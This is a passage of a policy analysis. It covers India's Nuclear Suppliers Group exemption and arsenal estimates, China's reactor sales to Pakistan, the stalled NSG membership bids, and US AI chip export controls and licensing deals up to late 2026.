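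If India had made an extra 60 to 100 kg of plutonium a year from 2014, it would have added 600 to 1,000 kg by 2024. Current estimates show no such increase. Mian and colleagues put India's weapon-grade plutonium at about 500 kg in 2006, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials now puts it at about 700 kg, give or take 160 kg. Dhruva's normal output alone should have added more than 200 kg over that period, since the physicists expected it to produce 20 to 25 kg a year.

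However, these figures cannot rule out the critics' mechanism. Outsiders estimate the stock mainly from the power of CIRUS and Dhruva and assumptions about how much of the time they ran. If India had secretly made weapon-grade plutonium in a closed power reactor, this method would probably miss it.

India's warhead count has grown much faster than its estimated stock of plutonium. India had perhaps 40 to 50 warheads in 2006. *New Nuclear Notebook* (Kristensen and Norris, 2012) estimated 80 to 100, and the Federation of American Scientists (2024) estimated about 172. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) put the number at about 190 in January 2026. The arsenal roughly quadrupled in twenty years, which looks like strong support for Kimball's warning about freed uranium.

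But India could have built many of these warheads without any freed uranium. In 2006 it already had enough plutonium for about 100 weapons but had assembled only half that number. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) estimates that at the end of 2014 India had enough plutonium for about 138 and had built about 100. The Dhruva reactor, which needs only about 30 tonnes of uranium a year, kept adding to the plutonium stock. Recent estimates also assume that each warhead needs less plutonium. Eastern Eye's *India has 190 nuclear warheads, potential to produce up to 225* gives a possible total of up to 225 warheads, or about 3 kg each if the stock is 700 kg.

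India also had strategic reasons to expand its arsenal. Kristensen and Korda write that over the past decade it has put more resources into long-range weapons apparently aimed at China, and that rivalry with Pakistan still strongly influences its planning. The estimate of 190 warheads includes about 30 for missiles still in production, according to PTI's *India's nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads* (2026). India would probably have wanted these weapons whether or not it could buy foreign uranium for its power stations.

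The largest change is in highly enriched uranium. The 2006 estimate was at most 700 kg, while the International Panel on Fissile Materials puts the stock at 5.7 tonnes at the start of 2024, give or take 2 tonnes. The Panel believes most of it is for submarine reactors. Producing an extra five tonnes at 30% enrichment would take roughly 360 tonnes of natural uranium, or about 20 tonnes a year. Imports may have made this easier, but Indian mines alone could have supplied that much. The submarines serve the nuclear arsenal, since India may have begun deploying a few warheads on one of them.

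The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the critics made. Imports gave India the option of expanding its arsenal quickly without giving up much electricity, but there is no public sign that it has done so on the scale Mian and colleagues described.

### India's record on its promises

India has not tested a nuclear weapon since May 1998, so the suppliers have never had to decide what to do about a test. India had already kept its testing moratorium for ten years when they adopted the exemption, although it had little nuclear trade to lose during that time. This suggests that the exemption is at most one of several reasons the moratorium has continued.

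India does now have something to lose if suppliers stop selling it uranium. In August 2026 a parliamentary committee said that domestic production met only about 30% of the 5,400 tonnes of uranium oxide that India's future heavy-water reactors would need each year (News Arena India, 2026). But the 2008 agreement with the United States envisaged a strategic reserve of nuclear fuel in India. A large reserve would let India keep its reactors running for some time after deliveries stopped, and India has several suppliers, which might not all stop at once.

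India signed its Additional Protocol in May 2009 and brought it into force in July 2014. The protocol met the suppliers' wording, but it is much weaker than the standard one and inspectors gained little from it. It mainly requires India to report nuclear exports and makes it easier for inspectors to travel and communicate. It does not let them search the country for undeclared nuclear activity, a search that would make little sense in a state that openly runs an uninspected weapons programme.

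India's export controls are more plausibly a success. India passed its main law against exporting weapons technology in 2005, before the exemption, but it has since kept its control lists close to the suppliers' lists. It joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods in December 2017, and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological materials, in January 2018. All three admit new members by consensus, so every existing member accepted India's controls as good enough. India's bid to join the NSG itself has not succeeded.

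The United States promised in November 2010 to support India's membership of all four export control groups. The exemption helped India's case by showing that governments could treat it as a partner in export control despite its nuclear weapons. India also wanted the status that membership brings, so it might have tightened its export controls even without the nuclear trade. There is no public evidence that India has passed enrichment or reprocessing technology to another country, but it already had good reasons not to do so before 2008.

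India has done least to limit its production of nuclear weapons material. It promised to work towards a treaty banning such production, but governments have not negotiated one, and India still makes plutonium and highly enriched uranium for military use. This is consistent with its promise, which did not require it to stop without a treaty.

### What would have happened anyway

Without the exemption, Russia could still have finished the first two reactors at Kudankulam, and India would have gone on building its own. Indian engineers enlarged their standard reactor from 220 megawatts to 540 and then 700, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Some of these power stations would have run below capacity for lack of fuel. Dhruva would have kept running, and the breeder would still have been closed to inspectors.

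Without the exemption, India very probably would not have imported the uranium, bought the later Russian reactors or opened eight more power reactors to inspection. It offered the inspections as part of the deal, and under the 1992 rule, opening only those eight would not have entitled it to buy anything.

The United States also wanted a closer partnership with India, and it has made more progress on this aim. American arms sales to India rose from almost nothing in 2008 to a total of more than $20 billion by 2020. The two countries' shared concern about China would have drawn them together in any case, but India probably would not have accepted close military ties with a government that still led an embargo against its nuclear industry. Robert Einhorn, a former American non-proliferation official, told Congress in 2006 that India had received virtually all it wanted and that the American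 gains were "for the most part, speculative", in testimony published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. That was a fair description at the time, but the partnership has since materialized.

Einhorn also complained that the United States had asked for too little, and that criticism has held up better. India was running out of fuel in 2005, and the suppliers could have tried to trade uranium for inspection of the breeder or an end to the production of weapons material. Mian and colleagues argued that only a deal covering the breeder and every power reactor would have kept India's output of weapons material near its existing level. India might well have refused, because it got only 3% of its electricity from nuclear power and valued its weapons highly. The suppliers never found out, because the United States had accepted India's separation plan two years before the group voted.

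## Pakistan, China and the dispute over membership

Until the 2008 exemption, Pakistan was in the same legal position as India. The exemption named only India, so the 1992 rule still barred NSG members from selling reactors or fuel to Pakistan.

Pakistan had asked the United States for a nuclear deal like India's. President Bush turned it down in Islamabad in March 2006, saying that Pakistan and India had different needs and different histories. Pakistan's history included its confirmation in 2004 that A. Q. Khan had passed enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. China's attempt in 2008 to open India's exemption to "other states" also failed.

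According to Sputnik Arabic's *باكستان تحذر من تقويض نظام عدم الانتشار النووي وتتهم الهند بتعزيز ترسانتها* (2026), Pakistan was still making this complaint in October 2026. It warned that discriminatory exemptions and selective safeguards were undermining non-proliferation, particularly in South Asia, and accused India of building up its arsenal.

### China's reactors at Chashma and Karachi

Pakistan got reactors without an exemption because China kept selling them. China built four units of about 300 megawatts each at Chashma, in Punjab, which joined the grid between 2000 and 2017. It then built two much larger units at Karachi, using its new Hualong One design, which joined in 2021 and 2022 (World Nuclear News' *Ceremony marks first concrete for Pakistan unit*). An old Canadian reactor at Karachi closed in 2021, so all six of Pakistan's working power reactors are Chinese, with a combined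 capacity of 3,262 megawatts, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Pakistan* (2026).

A seventh reactor, Chashma 5, is under construction. The two countries first signed an agreement to build another Chashma unit in November 2010, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Pakistan* (2023). The state companies signed a further agreement in November 2017, this time for a Hualong One, and a $4.8 billion deal in June 2023 (World Nuclear News, *Agreement reached for Chashma unit 5*). Pakistan's nuclear regulator, PNRA (2024), licensed construction on 26 December 2024, and work on the foundations began around New Year. The Chinese company is financing 85% of the construction cost.

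China joined the NSG in 2004, and the full-scope condition has applied to its new contracts since then. It defends its later reactor sales to Pakistan with the grandfather clause, which exempts deals that a new member drew up before joining. The usual argument is that the reactors belong to a cooperation programme the two countries agreed on before 2004. Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, gives a bolder version, in which China claims that it concluded the supply agreements for all the reactors before 1992.

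The first two Chashma reactors raise no difficulty because China agreed to supply the first in 1991 and signed the contract for the second in spring 2004, shortly before joining the group. The argument is much weaker for the other five reactors. The November 2010 agreement for Chashma 5 came six years after China joined, and Chinese engineers had not yet designed the Hualong One in 2004.

China can reply that the clause covers "agreements" as well as contracts, and that a general promise to cooperate is an agreement. But if a promise counted without specifying how many reactors the supplier will provide, or by when, any supplier with an old partner outside the NPT could keep selling to it indefinitely. Russia had a better case at Kudankulam, because the original deal there at least concerned two particular reactors.

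Many members objected to the sales, as Hibbs reports, but the group could not stop them. According to its own account, which the IAEA circulated in May 2026, the group has no "mechanism for limiting supply" and takes no collective decisions on licences. Members needed China's consent to agree on a stricter reading of the grandfather clause, and they had little to threaten China with. Around 2010 American and French companies were building reactors in China, so a trade dispute might have hurt them more than it hurt China.

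The objectors' legal case was limited too, because the Chinese reactors are under item-specific safeguards. China was at most breaking a voluntary guideline.

### Did the Indian exemption cause the sales?

China had been supplying Pakistan for well over a decade when Bush and Singh announced their deal in July 2005, so the exemption cannot explain why the trade began. China also had its own reasons to continue, since Pakistan was an ally against India and, at Karachi, the first foreign customer for the Hualong One reactor. The generous financing suggests that China wanted these orders regardless of what the United States was doing for India.

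The timing means the Indian exemption could still have had some influence on China. China might have honoured the full-scope condition after finishing Chashma 2, and its agreements for the next five reactors all came after the American offer to India. China could well have felt less bound by the rule after seeing its rival's partner receive an exemption. But its legal ground was the grandfather clause, not the Indian exemption. Russia had already stretched that clause in the 1990s, and it would have been available even if the suppliers had refused India in 2008.

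The exemption more clearly weakened opposition to China's reactor sales to Pakistan. In 2001 the United States had called Russia's fuel sale to Tarapur a violation of Russia's commitments. After 2008, an American diplomat who objected to the Chashma sales had to explain why safeguards on the supplied items were enough for India but not for Pakistan. The diplomat could answer that the United States had asked for the group's consent while China had not, and that India had opened eight more reactors to inspection while Pakistan opened only the ones it was buying. Those differences are real, but an exception based on them is harder to defend in public than a rule that applied to every country outside the treaty.

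China would therefore probably have built most of these reactors anyway, though the protests would have been somewhat louder. Pakistan received the reactors without a separation plan or an Additional Protocol, which arguably gave it better terms than India, but it did not gain access to any other seller.

The Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation* also argues that the exemption led Pakistan to speed up its production of weapons material and deploy short-range nuclear weapons. Kimball predicted something similar in 2008. However, Pakistan was already building new plutonium reactors before the exemption, and it presents the short-range weapons as an answer to India's larger army. Fear of India's freed uranium may have added to these motives.

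### Why India wants a vote

India can already import uranium and reactors, and Hibbs expects membership to make no significant difference to India's foreign nuclear projects or its access to fuel. Membership would also add little protection against losing the exemption, because the members could revoke it only by consensus.

Membership would give India more influence over future rules. When the suppliers tightened their rules on enrichment and reprocessing in 2011, India was entitled only to consultations, whereas a member could have blocked the change. Joining now would not reverse that change, since repeal would also need consensus, but India could block further conditions or expansions of the control lists.

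Membership would also give India a say in how the group responds to India's conduct. Because the group decides by consensus, India could block a collective end to trade after it tested a nuclear weapon, unless the other members had agreed beforehand to exclude it from the decision. Each supplier could still stop its own sales, so membership would not fully protect India from the consequences of a test.

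India could use the same power to keep Pakistan out of the group and to block any exemption that would let other suppliers sell to Pakistan. If Pakistan joined first, its vote would give it equivalent power over India.

India also wants membership for the status it would bring. India denounced the group as an unjust cartel for three decades, but began to want a seat in the 2000s as it drew closer to the United States and came to see itself as one of the established nuclear powers. Hibbs also points to party politics, since the Congress party won the exemption and membership would let Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party claim a larger success.

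### The applications and the Seoul meeting

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group on 12 May 2016 (The Hindu's *Early decision on India's entry remains in larger global interest*, 2016). Six days later Pakistan wrote to the IAEA promising to follow the group's guidelines, and it applied the next day (IDSA's *India and the NSG Membership*). Participants told Hibbs that China had encouraged Pakistan to time its application to match India's.

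The members have a list of five factors to weigh when a government applies. The applicant should be able to supply items on the control lists, follow the guidelines and have export laws that put them into effect. It should support efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It should also belong to, and fully comply with, the NPT, one of several regional nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaties or "an equivalent international nuclear non-proliferation agreement".

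India and Pakistan plainly lacked the treaty membership, but the effect on their applications was less clear, because the list gives factors that members should consider "among others" and does not strictly exclude anyone. France helped found the group while refusing to sign the NPT, and Brazil joined two years before it entered the treaty. However, Brazil had already accepted full-scope safeguards, which neither India nor Pakistan had done.

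The members met in Seoul on 23 and 24 June. In their public statement, Nuclear Suppliers Group (2016), they said they had discussed how states outside the NPT might take part in the group and would continue those discussions. They did not mention either application.

In an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China's chief delegate, Wang Qun, called NPT membership "a mandatory standard" that China had not invented. He warned that repeated exceptions would make the non-proliferation system collapse. He denied that China had opposed India, saying that the entry of particular countries had never been on the agenda. He also said China understood India's need for nuclear power and was willing to cooperate with India. China had thus accepted that India could buy nuclear goods from members, but not that it could join the group.

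India's foreign ministry spokesman, Vikas Swarup, disputed part of this, saying friendly governments had told India that the discussion of new members was "certainly not hypothetical". Accounts of who resisted also differ. Some accounts Hibbs mentions attribute the resistance to China alone, while *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a Pakistani commentary in The News International, also names Switzerland and Austria.

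In 2008 China was unwilling to be the only member blocking India's exemption. By 2016 it was more powerful, but the large suppliers' interests had also changed. In 2008 Russia, France and the United States could not sell India new reactors until the group agreed. By 2016 they had that permission, and India's membership would not bring them new orders. China had more at stake than before, because India, if admitted first, could have blocked Pakistan's application.

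On 11 November the members met again in Vienna and began a two-step process. They would first look for a formula for all states outside the NPT, and only then take up individual applications. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *NSG Launches Two-Step Intergovernmental Process* (2016) that the formula must be "non-discriminatory and applicable to all non-NPT states" and must not damage the authority of the NPT.

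These two requirements are hard to reconcile with Wang's position in June, because if NPT membership is mandatory, no formula can admit a country outside the treaty. China may have softened its view, or it may have wanted a process that was unlikely to finish. Whatever its motive, China's insistence on a general rule was reasonable, and other members had asked for one. The Carnegie Endowment had argued in February 2016 that a policy for all non-NPT states would let the group make clear what the treaty meant to it.

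### Grossi's nine commitments

Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had just chaired the group and now heads the IAEA, led the search for a membership formula. On 6 December 2016 he circulated a draft note under which each applicant outside the NPT would confirm nine commitments. The table combines the first two commitments and compares them with what India and Pakistan had done by then.

| Commitment in the draft | India | Pakistan |
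|---|---|---|
| Separate civil facilities from military ones and declare the civil ones to the IAEA | Done under its separation plan | No comparable plan |
| Have a safeguards agreement covering all declared civil facilities | In force since 2009 | Agreements for particular facilities |
| Have an Additional Protocol for civil facilities | In force since 2014 | None |
| Keep imported items out of uninspected facilities | Already a condition of its imports | Already a condition of its imports |
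| Promise not to test | Voluntary moratorium | Voluntary moratorium |
| Describe its policy on the treaty banning nuclear tests | Possible without signing | Possible without signing |
| Work towards disarmament and support peaceful nuclear energy | Stated policy | Stated policy |
| Join a consensus of all other members on another non-NPT applicant | New | New |

India could have claimed almost at once that it met the draft criteria. The Arms Control Association, which published the draft, concluded that it required no non-proliferation commitment from India beyond those of September 2008. That may be slightly too harsh, because the draft included a promise not to test, which is stronger than a moratorium that India says it has a sovereign right to end. But the overlap was obvious, and the supposedly general criteria seemed to describe one applicant.

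Pakistan would have had more to do, but it could have done everything on the list. Its power reactors were already under safeguards, whereas India kept eight of its own closed to inspectors. It would mainly have needed a formal separation plan and an Additional Protocol, which could have been as undemanding as India's.

Israel, which has also stayed out of the NPT, signed the test-ban treaty in 1996, so it could have met that part of the draft more easily than either applicant. But a plan to separate civil from military nuclear facilities would have required it to acknowledge that it had military ones, which it has always avoided doing. North Korea, which tested two nuclear devices in 2016, would have failed under any interpretation of the draft.

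Even if Pakistan had met every condition, it would have gained less than India. The draft dealt only with membership and left the full-scope condition in place. India was already exempt from that condition, but Pakistan would still have needed its own exemption. It could therefore have joined the group while the other members were still not supposed to sell it reactors. This was a sound objection to the draft, and the Arms Control Association, which did not support Pakistan's bid, also raised it.

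The last commitment was meant to stop whichever country entered first from blocking the other. It would have worked only if all the other members already agreed, since China or any other member could still have refused. Hibbs also objects that one member would have given up its veto on a very important decision while the rest kept theirs. India might also have made the promise to get in and ignored it later, and the group could hardly have expelled India without India's consent.

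Critics in the arms control field wanted stricter conditions. Every existing member had signed the test-ban treaty, yet the draft required applicants only to describe their policy towards it. If a member tested a weapon, the others would hold consultations that "can result in" suspended trade or expulsion. Japan's nuclear agreement with India, signed a few weeks earlier, came with a note under which Japan would automatically suspend cooperation if India conducted a test.

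Pakistan's foreign ministry rejected the draft and repeated its call for a non-discriminatory, criteria-based approach, according to Dawn's *Pakistan rejects new formula for NSG membership*. One member objected to Grossi's procedure, and others thought he was favouring India. The members never adopted his formula.

### Criteria or a name

India wants the members to judge it on its own record, and sees no reason why its entry should wait until they trust Pakistan. The two applicants' very different histories as exporters support this position. A decision about India alone would also be simpler to negotiate, as it was in 2008.

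Pakistan answers that a general rule can also take conduct into account. The suppliers could have turned the seven Indian steps they listed in 2008 into conditions for any country outside the NPT, and added a condition on past exports. Khan's sales would have disqualified Pakistan at first, but Pakistan would have known what to change, and the suppliers would have had to say how long a bad record counts. Batool, writing from Islamabad in *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access*, argues for such technical criteria and accepts that Pakistan's illicit transfers still affect how members see it. She proposes that both countries strengthen their export laws and open more facilities to inspection.

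Governments can draft criteria with one country in mind, so criteria do not guarantee equal treatment. A commentator in The News International argued that membership conditions tailored to India would not really be criteria. The NPT's cutoff of 1 January 1967 is worded generally, but everybody knew which five countries it covered.

Criteria do not remove the veto either, because somebody has to decide whether an applicant has met them. South Asian Voices' *Criteria based approach will not help Pakistan join NSG* compares the case with Kazakhstan's attempt to join the Australia Group, which has set criteria for entry. Kazakhstan claimed to meet all of them, but every member still had to agree to admit it.

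The main advantage of criteria is that they can give a country a reason to change its behaviour. The commentator in The News International expected strict criteria to push both India and Pakistan to adjust their policies. That was more plausible before 2008, when India badly needed uranium that other countries could supply. By 2016 India could buy uranium from several countries, and Pakistan could get reactors from China. Membership offered them influence and prestige, which may not be enough to persuade either to sign a test ban or limit its production of weapons material.

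A general exemption would have been much harder to agree on in 2008. The United States wanted a partnership with India and had already refused Pakistan, so it had no interest in a text that might oblige suppliers to treat the two countries alike. Naming India made the agreement possible, but it also left Pakistan with nothing to gain from the suppliers by improving its conduct and gave China an argument it has used ever since.

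### Where the bids stand in late 2026

Neither India nor Pakistan has joined, and no decision appears to be close. In 2018 the members reported that discussions were "continuing" on the applications and the general question (Nuclear Suppliers Group, *Public Statement of the 2018 NSG Plenary*, 2018). *Player or pawn?* (Batool, 2023) reports that the annual meetings of 2022 and 2023 ended without progress on either bid. The chair's statement from the July 2025 meeting in Cape Town, published by South Africa's foreign ministry, did not mention the bids, and neither did Tropepi's review of the group's work since 2022 for the NPT conference in May 2026. The group's description of itself from the same month still lists 48 participating governments and the same five factors.

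The Indian government told parliament on 31 July 2025 that its application "remains under consideration". *India's Application for Membership to the NSG* (2025), from India's Department of Atomic Energy, says the government understood that no member explicitly opposed India, but that some had raised procedural objections "ostensibly on grounds of India's non-NPT status". The government had no plans to sign the NPT in order to join.

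Governments can have reservations about new members without explicitly opposing them. Hibbs found that several important suppliers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific did not want to admit India or Pakistan yet, although some of them officially supported India. A procedural objection lets a government delay India's entry without a quarrel. Some officials also had doubts about India's conduct in the three other export control groups it had joined between 2016 and 2018, and one told Hibbs that India had been "difficult" there. The official gave no details, so outsiders can't judge whether the complaint was fair. Pakistan belongs to none of those groups, so it has less of a record to examine.

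India continues to collect statements of support. In June 2026, during a visit by Modi, Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. Slovakia is an NSG member, but even a firm promise of its vote would not bring India in while any other member objected. Hibbs expects neither India nor Pakistan to join unless India and China reach an understanding, and the participants he spoke to in 2024 felt no pressure from either applicant to hurry.

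## AI chip exports: licences and exemptions since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began refusing licences for most sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It later issued a worldwide export rule, withdrew it, and made separate deals with several countries that wanted chips. These controls serve US national advantage, and no country can satisfy them by joining a treaty on AI.

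### Who could withhold what

Making an AI chip takes firms in several countries, and a few governments could each stop or badly slow production.

| Supplier | Main firms | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia, AMD, Synopsys, Cadence, Applied Materials | Chip designs, design software, several kinds of chipmaking machine |
| Taiwan | TSMC | Manufacture of most of the leading AI chips |
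| Netherlands | ASML | Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits and which nobody else sells |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, Nikon | Coating, cleaning and older printing machines, and specialised chemicals |
| South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | The fast memory that sits beside the processor |

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use item on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Controlling chip exports therefore requires persuading fewer governments.

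The United States has a legal tool that nuclear suppliers lacked. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad falls under American export law if its maker used certain American technology, software or machines. TSMC uses all three, so Washington did not need an agreement with Taiwan to stop it from making advanced chips for Chinese customers. For Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, Washington preferred to ask the two governments to write their own rules.

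### The first rules and the chips designed around them

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. They covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both, so Nvidia slowed its connection from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and continued to sell it legally to China as the A800.

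A year later BIS dropped the connection test and relied on processing performance and performance relative to chip size. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about a seventh of the processing performance of the H100, its leading chip, but very fast memory, so it was still good at running trained models. Chips are harder to cover with a control list than the inverters Pakistan bought in the 1970s, because the seller can redesign a chip to fall just below the limit and keep much of its value.

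The 2023 rules also required licences for exports to more than forty other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), mainly to stop chips from reaching China through them. Sales to Chinese-owned companies needed a licence in any country. Sales to other buyers in India did not need one. The United States had moved India into a favoured group for export licensing in 2018, after India joined three of the four main export control groups.

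Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, quotes Belfield's description of these rules as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". The comparison is fair in that both regimes deny exports. But India could have ended the nuclear embargo at any time by opening its facilities to inspection, whereas China could do nothing to qualify under the 2022 and 2023 rules. The chip controls also came without inspectors, and Ansari notes that they provide no means of checking who uses a chip after its sale, detecting its diversion through a third country, or preventing a barred company from renting equivalent computing power.

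### The Netherlands and Japan

American toolmakers lost Chinese orders in October 2022, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still sell. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan's new licence requirements for 23 kinds of equipment took effect that July. The Dutch requirements followed in September and covered ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet (EUV). ASML had never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government had withheld the licence since 2019.

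Neither country's rules named China, and each government still decides on its own licences, as NSG members do. But this time the United States acted first, accepted the loss of business, and then asked the others to follow, whereas in 1975 it let France's refusal limit what all the suppliers agreed to.

Acting first warned Chinese chipmakers that more controls were coming, and they bought equipment while they still could. China accounted for 46% of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2023. The grandfather clause in the 1992 nuclear rule had given buyers a similar opportunity.

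### The diffusion rule

BIS published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, describes it as a worldwide system with three tiers.

The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, which could buy with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo were in the third tier and could expect refusal. Nearly all other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Singapore and the Gulf states, were in the second tier.

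BIS gave each second-tier country a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027. A chip's total processing performance is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a country could import about 50,000 of them. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 H100s a year per company did not count towards the quota.

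There were three ways to get more:

- A company based in a second-tier country could apply for trusted status and buy the equivalent of up to about 320,000 advanced chips over two years.
- A large American cloud company could build data centres in these countries, as long as it kept at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one second-tier country.
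- A government could double its quota by agreeing with Washington on export controls and technology security.

Companies with trusted status had to guard their buildings, vet their staff, protect their networks to an American government standard and reduce their reliance on Chinese suppliers. These conditions protected chips and models from theft and diversion, but the rule did not require a buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities or to let anyone inspect how it trained them. According to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the American law firm Jenner & Block, the aim was to limit adversaries' access and keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

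This was the closest chip exporters have come to the NSG's 1992 rule, because the terms were public and applied to almost every country. But the conditions covered only particular companies and data centres, so they were closer to item-specific safeguards than to full-scope ones. A second-tier country could also meet every requirement and still remain in the second tier, whereas Argentina and Brazil became ordinary nuclear customers once their safeguards agreement was in force. The quota capped purchases even by compliant buyers, which the NSG has never done.

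India, which had not needed a licence before, now had a quota. The government's AI programme, which had arranged for about 18,700 processors in January 2025, would have fitted within it, but private companies were planning much larger data centres. Once again a general rule had put India outside the favoured group. This time an American list defined the group, and the Commerce Department could change that list without amending any treaty.

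### The withdrawal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it had downgraded dozens of countries "to second-tier status". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, also mentions protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

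The administration promised a replacement but took a long time to produce one. Meanwhile, the old rule remained in the regulations, so companies had to judge for themselves how far to comply, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditor to rule on the legal status of the press release announcing the change. BIS sent a draft replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The old rule was not formally rescinded until November 2026.

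The protests are understandable, since the diffusion rule restricted second-tier countries and gave them little they did not already have. It put new limits on more than a hundred countries, including many friendly ones, while the 1992 nuclear rule turned away only a few outsiders. American firms would also have lost sales.

### The bargains that followed

The Trump administration withdrew a rule that limited what Saudi Arabia and the UAE could buy. It announced the withdrawal on the day President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia, before he went on to the UAE. The administration then negotiated with each country, and later with China.

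| Buyer | Quantity | What the United States asked for | Type of condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Reportedly up to 500,000 advanced chips a year; 35,000 authorised for the state-linked company G42 in November 2025 | Matching investment in American data centres; protection against diversion | Investment and security |
| Saudi Arabia | 18,000 in a first order by the state company Humain; up to 35,000 authorised in November 2025 | Security measures and reporting, alongside a general pledge to invest $600 billion in the United States | Security and investment |
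| China, H20 (August 2025) | No published limit | 15% of the revenue | Revenue |
| China, H200 (January 2026) | At most half of what American customers had received | A 25% tariff, priority for American buyers, customer checks, no military use | Revenue, domestic supply and security |

#### The Gulf

The UAE plan centred on a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported that about a fifth of the chips would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. The UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to align its security rules with American ones.

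Licences came more slowly than the announcements suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the export to G42 of chips equivalent to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, about a third of the company's reported share for one year. Washington kept some influence over what the buyer did next by issuing licences in batches. Chips run for years after delivery without fuel from the seller, so most of the seller's leverage comes from being able to withhold the next shipment.

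The security conditions responded to American officials' worries about G42's past ties to Chinese firms. The company had agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The published terms did not cover how safely the Gulf states would develop AI.

#### Nvidia's sales to China

The United States stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then agreed in August to license them for 15% of the revenue. The NSG's guidelines include no comparable charge. Charging for permission also makes it harder for a supplier to argue that the goods are too dangerous to sell. Few H20s reached China after the agreement, because Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying them.

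In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. A rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) then replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. It covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory speed below a set limit.

An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or take up factory capacity that American users need. It must describe how the Chinese buyer will keep out military users, including those who connect remotely, and list remote users from China and seven other places. A buyer that rents out the chips may not give models trained on them to users the exporter has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips to confirm that they are no more powerful than the licence allows.

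Some of these detailed conditions resemble safeguards, but the exporter gathers most of the information from its own customer, and the laboratory checks the chip before export, so its check cannot show how the chip is later used. The rule's stated purpose is to maintain American "technological superiority". The 50% limit fits that purpose because it keeps China behind the United States whatever China does with the chips.

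TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new policy covers only exports from the United States, and direct shipments from abroad still face a presumption of refusal. The chips therefore pass through the United States on their way to China, and the government can collect a 25% tariff when they enter. Taxing them as imports avoids the US Constitution's ban on export taxes.

### China declines the chips

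Washington approved ten Chinese buyers of AI chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Some of the approved buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies that assist the Chinese military, according to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. But deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026).

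The Chinese government was now delaying the trade. In August it began letting in small numbers of chips under its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, and that Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland. American policy, however, was to presume refusal of licences for chips going to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. Hong Kong satisfied both governments because it is outside the mainland but American export law treats it as part of China.

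By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. If the tariff applied to the full value of those sales, it would have raised about $600 million.

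Reuters attributes Beijing's restrictions to its wish to depend less on American technology. Chinese companies still wanted the chips because demand for computing power was growing. India had made nearly the opposite choice at Tarapur, where it bought foreign fuel whenever a supplier would sell it. China has a much larger domestic industry to protect, and after three years of changing American rules it had good reason to doubt that supplies would last.

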